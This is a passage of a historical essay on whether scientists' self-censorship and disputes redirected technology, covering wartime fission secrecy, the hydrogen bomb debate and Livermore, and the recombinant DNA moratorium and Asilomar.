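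Open publication also helped the Americans. In a recording reproduced by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski said that until September 1939 the French and Fermi had practised "a kind of collaboration by publication". Early in 1940 Szilard read a French paper on uranium and water and saw that the mixture came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. He concluded that replacing the water with graphite would be enough. He recalled that nobody in the United States had run an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium since the previous June. A successful secrecy pact would have kept such results from German physicists, but Szilard had to rely on the same journals to revive work in the United States.

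### How the physicists came to censor themselves

In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite and asked it to delay publication. The American Institute of Physics, which handled the journal's production, agreed to hold the manuscript. Hoping to interest the government, he and Einstein also let the White House know that the paper would be published unless someone intervened. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, asked for a delay. But when Szilard pressed for a general secrecy policy at a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

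That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson used about four tons of graphite to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and found that the absorption was very low. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, then asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication as well.

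Nobody stopped Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley from publishing their discovery of neptunium, the first step in the process that Turner had predicted. They had not seen any connection with fission. The *Physical Review* printed their paper on 15 June, and physicists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, had persuaded one of its committees to take up censorship and had become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public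 spirit. Within weeks his group controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

Breit's scheme was close to the one that had failed in 1939, but he had several advantages. He needed the consent of editors in one country, whereas the earlier scheme had needed that of laboratories in four, and he wrote on behalf of a national academy. France was also collapsing as he sent his letters. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

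### Did the missing carbon figure send Germany to heavy water?

The best-known claim about this censorship concerns Fermi's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. German physicists concluded in 1941 that carbon absorbs too many, and from then on relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart argued that publishing Fermi's figure could have led them to take a different approach. After the war, Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, blamed an error by Walther Bothe, who he said had left air between his graphite blocks.

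Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German wartime reports and recalculated the results. Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as a target area, in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) or thousandths of a barn, called millibarns. The smaller the area, the better the moderator. In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen built a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across, from the purest material that German industry made in quantity, and measured how far neutrons spread through it. They then calculated the absorption, σₐ, from the formula

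σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, σₛ is the target area for collisions that merely deflect a neutron, and L is the distance over which the neutrons die away. They found L to be about 36 centimetres. For σₛ they used 4 barns, a rounded version of a pre-war Columbia measurement that Fermi also relied on, and got 9.2 millibarns. The modern value of σₛ is 4.93 barns, which brings the answer down to about 7.7.

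The error came from boron in the graphite, not from air gaps. Park and colleagues calculate that if air had filled even 1 per cent of the sphere, the measured absorption would have been about 17.7 millibarns. Boron absorbs neutrons some 240,000 times as strongly as carbon. Bothe and Jensen looked for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash, but boron escapes as a gas when graphite burns. They therefore attributed most of the absorption to the carbon itself, and gave it a value of 7.5 millibarns. Heisenberg had estimated 3, and the physicist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8.

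Fermi burned some American graphite in the same month and got the same puzzling result. The ash absorbed less than half as much as he expected from the boron measurements. Szilard guessed that the boron was boiling off, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had measured the boron, told him this was unlikely.

Bothe's measurement of neutron absorption was wrong for pure carbon but right for German graphite. Park and colleagues' corrected figures express all the impurities as the amount of boron that would absorb the same number of neutrons.

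| Graphite | Absorption, wartime figure (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, the German sample | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, ordinary American | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| DCC, ordinary American | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer, from selected coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Pure carbon would come out at about 3.2. The Siemens graphite's 7.7 is just below Höcker's limit of 7.8, but that doesn't show that it would have worked, because Höcker used rough data and ignored the neutrons that escape from the surface of any real reactor. In 1980 a former student of Bothe's showed that a reactor made with Siemens graphite would have been impractically large compared with Fermi's, which used about 350 tons of graphite.

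The difference came from the raw material. American firms made graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and in 1942 American physicists learned of an unusually pure kind from Pennsylvania. German manufacturers used imported American petroleum coke until the supply ended in January 1940, then turned increasingly to coal-based cokes. All coke was also scarce because the steel industry needed it. Joos tried to remove the boron with an electric current and failed. He found that carbon made from sugar was almost free of boron, but he proposed making only a few kilograms.

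### What publication could have added

Fermi withheld a figure of 3.0 millibarns, the same as Heisenberg's estimate of December 1939. German physicists had therefore been planning around the right number before Fermi measured it, and Bothe's experiment tested it. An American paper confirming it would have given Bothe a reason to suspect his sample. Even without one, Wilhelm Hanle, a colleague of Joos's, reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941, and by March 1942 he had measured about seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms. The Army circulated reports only to people who needed to know, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results. With them and a better value for σₛ that he adopted later, Bothe could have calculated 5.0 millibarns for carbon, almost exactly the figure the Manhattan Project used.

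Army Ordnance, which ran the programme, did know about the boron. In its review of February 1942, it accepted that carbon itself probably absorbed less than Bothe had found, but it rejected graphite because it thought nobody could practically make it purer. A published American result might have made a difference here, because Fermi had used tons of commercial graphite. It would have shown the Army that better material existed, though not how to get it without American coke. But the result was also misleading. By the corrected figures, Fermi's graphite probably absorbed more than 5 millibarns, so a German team that trusted his number might have wasted time on graphite. The Americans also had doubts about graphite, and in February 1941 Szilard thought that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising.

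Popp and colleagues also think that heavy water was the right choice for Germany, but they date the Army's decision to May 1940 while attributing it to a measurement that Bothe made eight months later. In June 1940 Bothe was still recommending that the Army build a carbon reactor at once, so it is more plausible that the Army decided after his measurement.

By the same four questions, the secrecy of 1940 probably didn't redirect the German programme. Graphite was a real option in America but barely one in Germany, where Army Ordnance made the choice. No document shows that the withheld American paper affected that choice. Boron, the coke shortage and the Army's demand for quick results are enough to explain the outcome.

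McMillan and Abelson's paper, which was published despite the push for secrecy, offers a rough test of whether secrecy mattered. Popp and colleagues report that German scientists learned from it that a long-lived element 94, plutonium, would form in a reactor. A physicist who knew the theory of fission could infer that plutonium would make a bomb. Popp and colleagues consider plutonium the only route to a bomb that Germany could conceivably have taken, and only if a determined programme had begun by about mid-1940. The paper appeared in June 1940, and no such programme followed.

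If the missing carbon figure misled anybody, it was more likely Germany's enemies than Germany. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in June 1940 with the French stock of heavy water, and Weart says that the British followed their lead in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Soviet physicists did not take carbon seriously at first either. Nobody has tested these two cases as closely as Park and colleagues tested the German one.

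## Did physicists' disputes over the atomic and hydrogen bombs change what was built?

By the summer of 1945 American physicists had moved from arguing about what to publish to arguing about how to use the bomb. Hardly any had questioned building it before Germany's defeat, as Galison and Bernstein (1989) point out in *In Any Light*, and even afterward only a few opposed dropping it on Japan.

Most of those few worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose physicists had built the first reactor. On 11 June a committee there under James Franck, a refugee from Germany, sent the government a report arguing against a surprise attack. The committee, which included Szilard, warned that such an attack would cost America the trust of other countries and start an arms race, and suggested first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later the government's Scientific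 Panel disagreed, because its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They were Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed public terms of surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held the petition back, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

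The dissenters did not change the decision to use the atomic bomb. A handful of officials made that decision, and they could weigh the Chicago scientists' objections against advice from four physicists they already relied on.

### Who won civilian control?

The dissenters had more success in the next dispute, over who would run atomic energy in peacetime. In October 1945 Congress took up a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have let serving military officers run the new agency. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it. Younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose it, lobbied senators and reporters, and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act, which put the production of bombs and their explosive material under five civilian commissioners.

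Without the scientists' protest, the first bill, drafted by the War Department, might well have passed within weeks, so they deserve some of the credit for stopping it. But they had strong allies in Truman's own administration who also disliked the bill, and within a few months Truman had turned against it too.

The change of ownership had little effect on the weapons themselves. In *The Super, The System, and Its Critical Problems*, the historian Anne Fitzpatrick describes the new Atomic Energy Commission as civilian in principle but in practice built on top of the army's wartime system. The Act also kept strict secrecy and gave the armed forces a liaison committee. It gave scientists a formal way to be heard by setting up a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers to counsel the commission. Oppenheimer became the committee's chairman.

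### What the advisers said about the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, fuses light ones, mainly those of deuterium, the form of hydrogen found in heavy water. Deuterium is cheap, so anyone who could ignite it could make an explosion of almost any size. Fermi suggested the idea of a hydrogen bomb to Teller in 1942.

Most of the leading physicists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb at least once. Fermi recommended it in 1944, opposed it on moral grounds late in 1945, favoured it again by 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Lawrence opposed it alongside Fermi in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949. Galison and Bernstein therefore reject the usual story of two fixed camps and describe Teller as the most consistent of the main participants.

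After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, advocates of the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, called for a crash programme to build it. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its advisers, and eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, given a concerted effort. Its members warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that they could not tell whether the Super would cause more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. None of them would endorse a high-priority programme.

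They supported other kinds of nuclear weapons and in effect proposed a different technical direction. They asked for more uranium and plutonium, for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, and for continued work on the booster, a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to make its explosion more efficient.

They disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the Super. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it because they feared it might become "a weapon of genocide". They answered the objection that the Russians might build one anyway by arguing that an American programme would not deter them, and that the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs.

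Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied renouncing it to inviting other nations to make the same pledge. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test that broke the pledge. If Stalin had refused, Fermi and Rabi would have left the question open, while the six would still have opposed building the bomb.

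### The case for building it

Teller had given the main opposing argument in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. If the bomb was possible, he wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and scientists could only delay it by some years. He added that international control would be more stable if governments understood the full danger. Herbert York, a physicist on Lawrence's staff at the time, summarises the advocates' later position in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). They thought the Russians were bound to succeed eventually, so if the United States abstained, it would become a second-class power at best and have to surrender at worst. They saw no moral difference between the Super and any other weapon. Teller also argued in a March 1950 article that scientists should find out what was possible and leave the decision to the American people and their representatives.

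Lawrence planned a giant accelerator to supply the programme with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen (Hacker 1993, *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*). Lewis Strauss, a financier and one of the five commissioners, wrote to Truman in November 1949 that it would be unwise to renounce unilaterally a weapon that an enemy could be expected to have.

The commission divided three to two against the Super. Strauss and Gordon Dean recommended a secret approach to Moscow about controlling weapons of mass destruction, according to *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the memorandum that the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to Truman. If that failed and the Defense Department agreed, they thought America should go ahead with the bomb and announce that it was doing so. Dean thought that renouncing the weapon would give the Russians a potential monopoly, and that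 a bomb able to obliterate Moscow might make them postpone a war.

All five commissioners accepted two technical premises. One was that by 1956 the Super might add little to the area America could destroy in retaliation, compared with spending the same effort on fission bombs, which helped the opponents. The other was that the Russians could probably build a Super about as quickly as the Americans, which helped the advocates.

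Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, and a congressional subcommittee had returned from visits to Berkeley and Los Alamos eager for an immediate programme. Scientists who favoured the bomb had helped to create that enthusiasm. But the Soviet atomic test had changed the politics, and even a united scientific community would probably have had to argue very hard to get a different decision.

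### From a bad design to a good one

Nobody yet had a design that would work. For years Los Alamos had concentrated on a design historians call the Classical Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite part of a mass of liquid deuterium and the burning would spread through the rest. But deuterium has to reach hundreds of millions of degrees to ignite, and it rapidly loses heat as radiation. Adding tritium lowers the ignition temperature. Tritium was extremely hard to make, but most of the staff believed a few hundred grams would be enough.

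In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and several colleagues worked through the ignition problem by hand and found how serious the need for tritium was. A further calculation on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, convinced almost everybody except Teller and John Wheeler that the Classical Super could not practically be ignited. Early in 1951 Ulam proposed compressing the fuel, and he and Teller arrived at a design in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses it. With this design, a small fission explosion could set off a fusion explosion of any size.

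Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". His opposition had evidently rested partly on the weakness of the earlier design. Los Alamos tested the new design in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. The device, code-named Mike, released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times more than the first atomic bombs. Its liquid deuterium made it far too bulky to use as a weapon, and a version that an aircraft could carry followed in 1954.

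### Did the opposition delay the bomb?

In 1953 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked prominent scientists how much time the country had lost in developing the hydrogen bomb. Teller answered four years and five months, from September 1945 to February 1950. Wheeler thought a start in 1946 would have put the project four years ahead. The mathematician John von Neumann said the work had resumed in 1950 almost exactly where it had stopped in 1946.

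The advisers' report can account for very little of the delay to the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, because Truman overruled them three months after they signed it on 30 October 1949. The charge that they held up the bomb has to rest on the years before, when the committee kept work on it to a minimum without opposing it.

Fitzpatrick gives other reasons for the slow progress. No machine before the early 1950s could simulate the whole explosion, and von Neumann estimated that doing it by hand would take a hundred or more people several years. The United States had no plant designed to make tritium. In *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, another part of her study, she shows that Los Alamos was thinly staffed after the war. Its theorists completed one machine calculation for a fission bomb in 1946 and two in 1947, and preparations for the 1948 tests then took up all of their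 punched-card equipment. The armed forces had little interest in the Super and knew almost nothing about it. In his answer to Congress, Teller left out that he had moved away from Los Alamos in 1946 and had suggested in 1947 postponing work on the Super for two years.

Two facts leave open the possibility that physicists' moral objections slowed work on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had such objections late in 1945, just as Los Alamos was setting its peacetime priorities. And in 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew some of its energy from fusion, which it had developed with teams of human calculators and no fast computers. The shortage of computers therefore did not rule out every kind of thermonuclear weapon, though the Soviet bomb yielded only about 400 kilotons and could not be enlarged without limit as the Teller-Ulam design could.

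Fitzpatrick refuses to estimate any delay to the hydrogen bomb, arguing that nobody knows how long one ought to take to build. She traces the claims of lost time to the Air Force and to critics of Los Alamos such as Teller. On her evidence, a presidential order in 1946 would probably have brought the bomb forward somewhat, but by much less than Teller claimed, because Los Alamos would have spent the time on a design that could not work.

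### What following the committee would have cost

York instead asked how much danger America would have faced if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Russians would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have begun a crash programme after detecting their test of August 1953. He then constructed two alternative histories.

| Event | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
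|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb using some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have reached the same stage within a few months of each other. York thinks this would have mattered little, since building a large stockpile after a first test usually takes several years, and America had more production capacity. It also had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which Hans Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the Super. In the more probable case, the Russians would have taken longer without the Mike test, which showed them that a much better design existed and whose fallout may have given them clues to it.

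York became the first director of the laboratory that Teller campaigned for, so he had no obvious reason to defend Teller's opponents. His argument about fallout is the weakest part of his case. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet bomb, recalled that an attempt to analyse traces of Mike failed because a chemist poured the sample away. Sakharov also believed that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness. That belief doesn't damage York's estimate of the risk, which already assumes Soviet defiance, but it does make the eventual agreement he hoped for look less likely. York himself put the chance of an agreement well below even.

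Truman's decision therefore seems to have brought the hydrogen bomb forward by about three years in America and by up to three in the Soviet Union. The physicists' dispute did not cause this, since the side that wanted a different result lost.

### A second laboratory

The quarrel did lead to a new institution. Teller left Los Alamos, believing it was not trying hard enough, and lobbied for a competing laboratory. Like the dissenting managers in the model of spinoff firms, he needed a sponsor, and he found one in the Air Force. Early in 1952 he briefed its secretary, Thomas Finletter, who reportedly stood up and said "give us this weapon and we'll rule the world". The Air Force then threatened to set up its own laboratory in Chicago unless the commission created one.

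Hacker shows that Lawrence made it easy for the commission to give in. His accelerator project already occupied a disused naval air station at Livermore, forty miles from Berkeley, and young physicists from his laboratory had just run a successful experiment in a Los Alamos bomb test. Oppenheimer and Dean, the main opponents of a second laboratory, later testified that this ready-made staff and site had helped to change their minds. Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with York in charge and 123 employees, and two years later it had well over a thousand.

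Livermore had no part in designing Mike, the first hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos tested two months after the new laboratory opened. Teller had argued for the new laboratory by claiming that the hydrogen bomb was being neglected, but the split instead influenced the kinds of warheads that were built later.

In her doctoral thesis *Warhead politics*, the main study of the rivalry, Sybil Francis attributes the different strategies of Los Alamos and Livermore to military demand, support in Congress for competition, Livermore's position as the second laboratory, and an informal rule against duplicating work. Los Alamos was already improving designs that worked, so the rule left Livermore with ideas that Los Alamos had passed over or never tried, which were more likely to fail.

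Livermore's first designs failed. Its first test, in March 1953, was of an unusual fission device, and the explosion was so weak that more than half of the tower holding the device stayed standing. Staff still pinned up photographs of the result half a century later, according to the laboratory's magazine, Science & Technology Review (2002). Designs tested in 1954 also fell far short of expectations. Livermore's fission designs began to succeed in 1955 and its thermonuclear ones in 1956.

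### The Polaris warhead

At a Navy conference on anti-submarine warfare in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1956, Teller said that a much lighter warhead with the power of a million tons of TNT would be possible within five years, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. Asked whether this applied to the Navy's planned ballistic missile, Teller replied, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the warhead would have to be less than a tenth the size of any earlier one. Livermore's designers had not shown that they could make it.

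The Navy's Polaris programme began that December. Livermore took part enthusiastically in the feasibility study, while Los Alamos made only a token contribution, and Livermore won the assignment in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October, the Defense Department asked for the first warheads by 1960 instead of 1963. Livermore's designers devised new arrangements for both stages of the bomb, and the submarine *George Washington* went on patrol with sixteen armed missiles in November 1960. Most later American strategic warheads descend from the Polaris design, according to a Livermore official quoted in the laboratory's magazine. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) records that Livermore had designed most of the warheads in the strategic stockpile by the end of the 1960s.

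Francis says in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), a press article reposted by Philosophy of Science Portal, that competition between the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories drove innovation in the arms race as much as competition with the Soviet Union did. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) also credits the rivalry with large reductions in the size and weight of thermonuclear weapons, and counts more than fifty formal design contests during the Cold War. The laboratories could also expose each other's mistakes, as when Los Alamos showed that a Livermore scheme for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion would not work.

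Smaller warheads were coming even without the rivalry between the laboratories, and military demand is the obvious alternative explanation for them. Livermore proposed small fission weapons in 1953 partly because the Army could use them in artillery shells, and Sputnik brought the Polaris deadline forward. Los Alamos was already considering "light" and "very light" fission bombs in 1948, four years before it had a rival, and it later designed the warhead for Trident, the Navy's third generation of submarine missiles.

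But demand explains the timing of Polaris less well. The Navy created the programme five months after Teller offered a warhead well beyond what anyone had proved possible, so a laboratory looking for work helped shape what its customer wanted. Los Alamos, with a full programme and a more cautious record, had less reason to make such a promise. The split probably brought compact thermonuclear warheads forward by some years and set the pattern for those that followed. This was a real change, though smaller than either faction had wanted in 1949, and it depended on a state willing to pay for two laboratories and for early failures at one of them.

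### The hearing of 1954

By 1953 Strauss was chairman of the commission. That December it suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, after the former chief of staff of the Joint Committee wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The charges mainly concerned his old Communist associations but included his resistance to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in spring 1954, Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority cited his character and associations and said his opinions on the bomb had played no part.

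The decision against Oppenheimer removed an unusually influential adviser. York observes that his many overlapping committee posts had given him much more influence than a list of them would indicate. The decision also showed other scientists that dissent could end their careers as advisers. Nobody could advise on secret weapons without a clearance, which the commission could withdraw, and opinions that the government had asked for could later appear among the charges. Many physicists blamed Teller and shunned him for years, which left the profession more bitterly divided than it had been during the argument of 1949.

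Scientists kept their place in government, however. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee and kept advising President Eisenhower, who appointed a full-time science adviser after Sputnik. Bethe, who had also opposed the Super, led a 1958 study of whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests, and later that year the two countries stopped testing for almost three years. Both men kept their influence by arguing about particular treaties and weapons from inside the government. The commission gave Oppenheimer its Fermi Award in 1963 but never restored his clearance, and the US energy secretary annulled the 1954 decision only in 2022.

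## Did the recombinant DNA dispute redirect genetic engineering?

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Their leader, Paul Berg of Stanford University, had looked to the physicists for a precedent and studied Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. The biologists' moratorium held for seven months, until they replaced it with rules, whereas the physicists' first secrecy pact had collapsed within weeks. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan records no known violation of the moratorium. The quarrel over the rules lasted much longer, and it was most likely to change the technology itself during a race to make human insulin.

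### Cutting, joining and copying DNA

Cells make proteins by reading their genes, so a bacterium that carries a human gene can in principle make a human protein. By 1973 biologists could put foreign genes into bacteria in five steps.

1. They cut the foreign DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that recognises a short sequence of DNA's chemical letters and cuts there. Some of these enzymes leave a few unpaired letters at each end.
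2. They use the same enzyme to cut a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome.
3. They mix the two. The unpaired letters match, so the foreign piece fits into the gap in the ring, and another enzyme seals the joints.
4. They add the rings to bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The plasmid often carries a gene for antibiotic resistance, so a dose of antibiotic kills the bacteria that have not taken it up.
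5. The survivors multiply and copy the foreign gene along with the plasmid. A single *E. coli* can become 100 billion in a day, according to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute.

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, was close to cloning genes, which means copying them inside bacteria. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters, into *E. coli*, and she described the plan at a summer course on Long Island. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she presented it as a step toward genetic engineering. Robert Pollack, who taught her there, feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and telephoned Berg to say so. Berg was outraged at first, but he could not convince himself that the experiment was free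 of risk. He stopped the work because he decided he had no right to take that risk on behalf of the people around him.

Cloning became easy in 1973, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a single cutting enzyme to join genes from two kinds of bacteria, and *E. coli* copied the combined DNA. Soon afterwards John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to clone frog DNA. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg taking many calls from scientists who wanted the materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about its dangers.

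### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

A conference in June 1973 prompted a warning to the National Academy of Sciences that "such hybrid molecules may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", as quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. The Academy asked Berg to lead a study group. On 26 July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter in three leading journals.

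"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter published in Science in 1974, asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that they did not already have. The other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The letter also advised caution with ordinary animal DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences that resemble those of tumour viruses. The fear in each case was that a harmless gut bacterium would acquire a dangerous gene, escape from the laboratory and pass from person to person, though nobody had evidence either way.

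The signatories also promised an international meeting, which opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 140 scientists came, along with a few lawyers and 16 reporters, who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists argued for three days without settling much. On the last evening the lawyers told them that they could be personally liable for an accident, which by Berg's account "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers then worked late into the night on a statement that sorted experiments into four levels of risk and set precautions for each. Nearly everybody accepted it the next morning.

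Within a day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. These combined two kinds of protection:

- **Physical containment** ran from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, the equivalent of a military laboratory for germ warfare. A P3 laboratory controlled its air and waste and required workers to change their clothes.
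- **Biological containment** meant using bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Biologists bred a crippled strain of *E. coli* that bile, detergent or sunlight would kill.

The NIH guidelines banned some experiments outright, but the agency could enforce them only on those who took federal money, so privately funded companies could legally ignore them.

### Was the danger imaginary, and who should judge it?

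The organisers accepted that they were guessing, so they made precautions strictest where a mistake might be worst and planned to loosen or tighten them as evidence came in. They also hoped to show that scientists could regulate themselves, since the likely alternative was a law written by people who knew less.

Watson had signed the 1974 letter but soon called himself a "jackass" for doing so. At Asilomar he wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines, arguing that nobody could measure the risks. He later compared the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist at Stanford, expected cloning to transform the making of drugs such as insulin, and worried that any recommendations would become law. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School sat on the committee that drafted the NIH guidelines but called the dangers "imaginary."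 An inquiry later found that he had followed the guidelines anyway. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids, objected more narrowly that virologists had dominated the discussion and put the strictest limits on people who worked with bacteria.

Others thought that Asilomar's agenda was too narrow. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of altering human genes and of military uses. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but never did. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of the antiwar movement, sent the meeting an open letter, which said, "Decisions at this crossroad of biological research cannot be made without public participation" (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).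 Members of the group at MIT also surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, and drew attention to poor safety training and the lack of clean places to eat.

Two biologists objected to the research itself. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, argued that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped. Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology feared the effects of breaching a barrier that evolution had kept between bacteria and higher organisms. Assigning containment levels could not resolve these objections, because they did not depend on any one experiment being dangerous.

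The critics' charge of self-interest had more support than they knew. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method. Stanford's lawyers said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally, and Cohen argued that the income should go to the university instead of private firms. Few people at Asilomar had heard about the application. Robert Helling, a co-author of the original experiments, had heard about it and recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it with him there.

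### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. In June 1976 a local newspaper's cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long fought the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for a car park. He called a public hearing for 23 June, which happened to be the day the NIH published its guidelines.

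Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) reproduces some of the exchanges. Mark Ptashne of Harvard said that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked him what he would do if one did. Clem had decided that he could not judge the science, so he looked at how scientists had written the rules, and objected that people with a stake in an activity should not regulate it. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT and a critic of the research, compared the guidelines to safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Maxine Singer had helped to organise Asilomar and had been among its more cautious voices, but she now defended the research.

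Vellucci proposed a two-year ban. Two weeks later the council chose a three-month moratorium instead and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of city residents, including a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Nobel laureates. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some additions, such as monitoring the health of laboratory workers and checking whether altered organisms survived or escaped. The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance that also banned P4 work and, unlike the NIH guidelines, applied to private firms.

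Rather than wait for permission to start again at home, Harvard biologists looked for bench space at MIT's existing P3 laboratory, at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, and further away. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden experiments that the NIH allowed. The hearings moved and delayed some work but did not end any line of research. According to the historian Matthew Cobb, the NIH had relaxed its rules before Harvard's own laboratory was ready, and Harvard turned it into offices.

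### The race for insulin

In the mid-1970s, diabetics injected insulin from cows and pigs. Making human insulin in bacteria was an obvious commercial goal for recombinant DNA, and three groups in the United States led the field. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) gives the most detailed history of these groups, drawing on interviews with several of the scientists.

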